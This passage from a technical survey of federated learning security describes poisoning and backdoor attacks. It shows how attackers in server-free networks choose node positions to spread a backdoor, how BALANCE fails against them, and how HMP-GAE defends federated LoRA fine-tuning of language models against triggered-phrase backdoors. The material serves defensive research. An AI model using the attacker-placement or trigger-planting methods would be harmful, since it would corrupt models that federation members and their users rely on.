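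Clean data help a server defend the model only on the types of input they include. If one input in a thousand is of a rare type, a random set of 100 clean examples has about a 10% chance of including any. A server with such a set can test for general damage after every round, even under secure aggregation, but it would usually miss a backdoor on the rare type.

### Federations without a server

Some federations have no server. Each client, or node, trains its own model, exchanges it with a few neighbours, and averages what it receives. Its neighbours do the same, so the effects of a poisoned model can reach honest nodes that never had contact with an attacker.

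When each node combines its own model only with those of its neighbours, the share of attackers across the whole network can be misleading. Attackers may make up 10% of all nodes but three of one node's four neighbours. Counting its own model, that node has two honest models and three malicious ones, so even the median offers no protection.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, asked which nodes an attacker should take over. Two neighbours $i$ and $j$, with $d_i$ and $d_j$ connections, give each other's models the weight $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, and each node gives its own model the remaining weight. If $W$ is the table of all these weights, the influence of a set of malicious nodes $B$ on the honest nodes $H$ over $T$ rounds is

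$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}(W^t)_{ik}$$

The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ measures how much of node $k$'s model reaches node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. For five nodes in a line, an attacker at one end has an influence of 0.08 after one round and 0.19 after two, compared with 0.17 and 0.33 for an attacker in the middle. The attacker can calculate these values before training, without knowing anyone's data.

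The tests of the method used MNIST, plain averaging and six kinds of network, with five malicious nodes among 50. The untargeted attackers added the same large error to their models in every round, and the targeted attackers trained a backdoor triggered by a small white square. The table gives the results for four of the networks, averaged over the honest nodes.

| Network | Accuracy loss, random nodes | Accuracy loss, chosen nodes | Backdoor success, random nodes | Backdoor success, chosen nodes |
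|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| A few well-connected hubs | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby nodes | 15.2 points | 20.6 points | 32.3% | 48.9% |

The attackers' position in the network mattered more for the backdoor than for the untargeted attack, probably because the backdoor faded within a few steps of its source, while the untargeted error was strong enough to spread from almost anywhere. A test with randomly placed attackers can therefore seriously underestimate a backdoor's effect in a network with hubs or a dense core.

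The robust rule BALANCE did not stop well-placed attackers. Under this rule, each node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. With four malicious nodes among 20, placed as in the original BALANCE tests, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the four attackers to positions that favoured the attack raised these success rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. From those positions, an untargeted attack also did increasing damage over 300 rounds, while from the original positions it did little.

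The limit in this test was loose, however. At the start of training, a node accepted any model whose distance from its own was at most 1.5 times the length of its own weight vector, and this multiple fell to 0.91 by the end. A model with every weight set to zero would therefore have passed for the first 81% of training. A tighter limit might have stopped more of the attack, but it could also have rejected honest neighbours with different data. In the experiments, every node also had similar data, and the attacker was assumed to know the whole network.

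Some of the danger comes from how the nodes are connected. In a ring where each node has two neighbours, two attackers who aren't next to each other split the honest nodes into two groups that can communicate only through the attackers. No aggregation rule can then guarantee that the groups learn from each other. The groups can still train separately, and each node can check models against its own clean data, which most central servers lack. Better-connected networks still lack a defence that researchers have tested against both targeted and untargeted attacks from well-placed nodes.

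### Fine-tuning language models together

A federation can also adapt an existing large language model to its members' text. An untargeted attacker would make the model worse in general, while a targeted one might make it give a chosen answer whenever a certain phrase appears. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could last a long time, as it did in the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

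Clients usually don't send a change to every weight. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed, and training adds a change of the form

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{q}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables of numbers, $q$ is their inner width and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and $q = 8$, a client sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This should make proofs about updates cheaper, but it makes comparing them harder. The pairs $B = 1$, $A = 1$ and $B = -1$, $A = -1$ look like opposites, yet both give the change 1. A server that compared the factors could mistake one honest client for an attacker.

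Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, multiply the factors before comparing clients. Their October 2026 defence, HMP-GAE, works as follows:

1. The server groups each client with the clients whose updates are most similar to its own.
2. A small neural network summarises every update using information from its groups, then tries to reconstruct the groups from the summaries.
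3. A client gets less weight if its group memberships are hard to reconstruct or its summary has changed a lot since the previous round.

The tests used seven clients, two of them malicious, and two small models, Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion weights) and Llama-3.2 (about 1.2 billion). The models had to sort either news stories into four topics or questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten. The next table shows two of the four combinations of model and task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 50 is like choosing among 50 equally likely words or word parts.

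| Defence | News, Llama: accuracy | News, Llama: perplexity | Yahoo, Qwen: accuracy | Yahoo, Qwen: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2% | 69 | 54.1% | 1,258 |
| FoolsGold | 89.6% | 60 | 60.4% | 1,549 |
| FLTrust | 90.2% | 54 | 56.5% | 1,128 |
| HMP-GAE | 91.4% | 47 | 61.1% | 1,062 |

HMP-GAE had the best accuracy and perplexity in all four combinations, but its accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the next-best method's, and the tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs. On the news data, it reduced both attackers' weights to about zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers but excluded one honest client in most rounds.

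The study reports no results without an attack and none without a defence, so readers can't tell how much damage the attackers did or how much of it any method prevented. A perplexity above 1,000 is very poor for a language model, but the cause could be the attack or the fine-tuning itself. On Yahoo, FoolsGold had the second-best accuracy but the worst perplexity, which shows that accuracy on one task is a poor measure of general quality.

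Li and colleagues define an attack success rate but don't report one, so their study leaves protection against targeted behaviour untested. They report that HMP-GAE raised the model's confidence in its answers, but a backdoored model can give the attacker's answer with complete confidence. The method needs each client's individual update and clients that return for later rounds, so it suits a small group of institutions without secure aggregation better than a keyboard app.

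### The remaining gaps

An impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions, which an operator may be able to change, for instance by collecting clean data. Better methods or more thorough tests could close the other gaps in the table.

| Attacks | Missing protection | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | A small guaranteed error when clients' data differ and the server has only their updates | Proof: the error can be at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest spread |
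| Untargeted | Removal of all lasting error when attackers can change every round | Proof, for some strongly convex problems |
| Untargeted | Cheap comparison of clients under secure aggregation with one server and a large model | Missing work: the obstacle is cost |
| Targeted | Rejection of every false label on rare inputs while still learning from honest clients with rare data | Proof, if the server can't know the correct label |
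| Targeted | Reliable removal of small artificial triggers when the server can't see single updates | Missing work |
| Targeted | Evidence that a defence stops chosen behaviour in a federated language model | Missing tests: the October 2026 study reports no success rates |
| Both | Protection against half or more of the clients, with only updates and no assumption about how attackers behave | Proof |
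| Both | Protection against well-placed attackers in a federation without a server | Proof where attackers cut the network apart; otherwise missing work |
| Both | One defence that works under secure aggregation without client history or clean data, including against repeated backdoors | Proof for mislabelled rare inputs; otherwise missing work |
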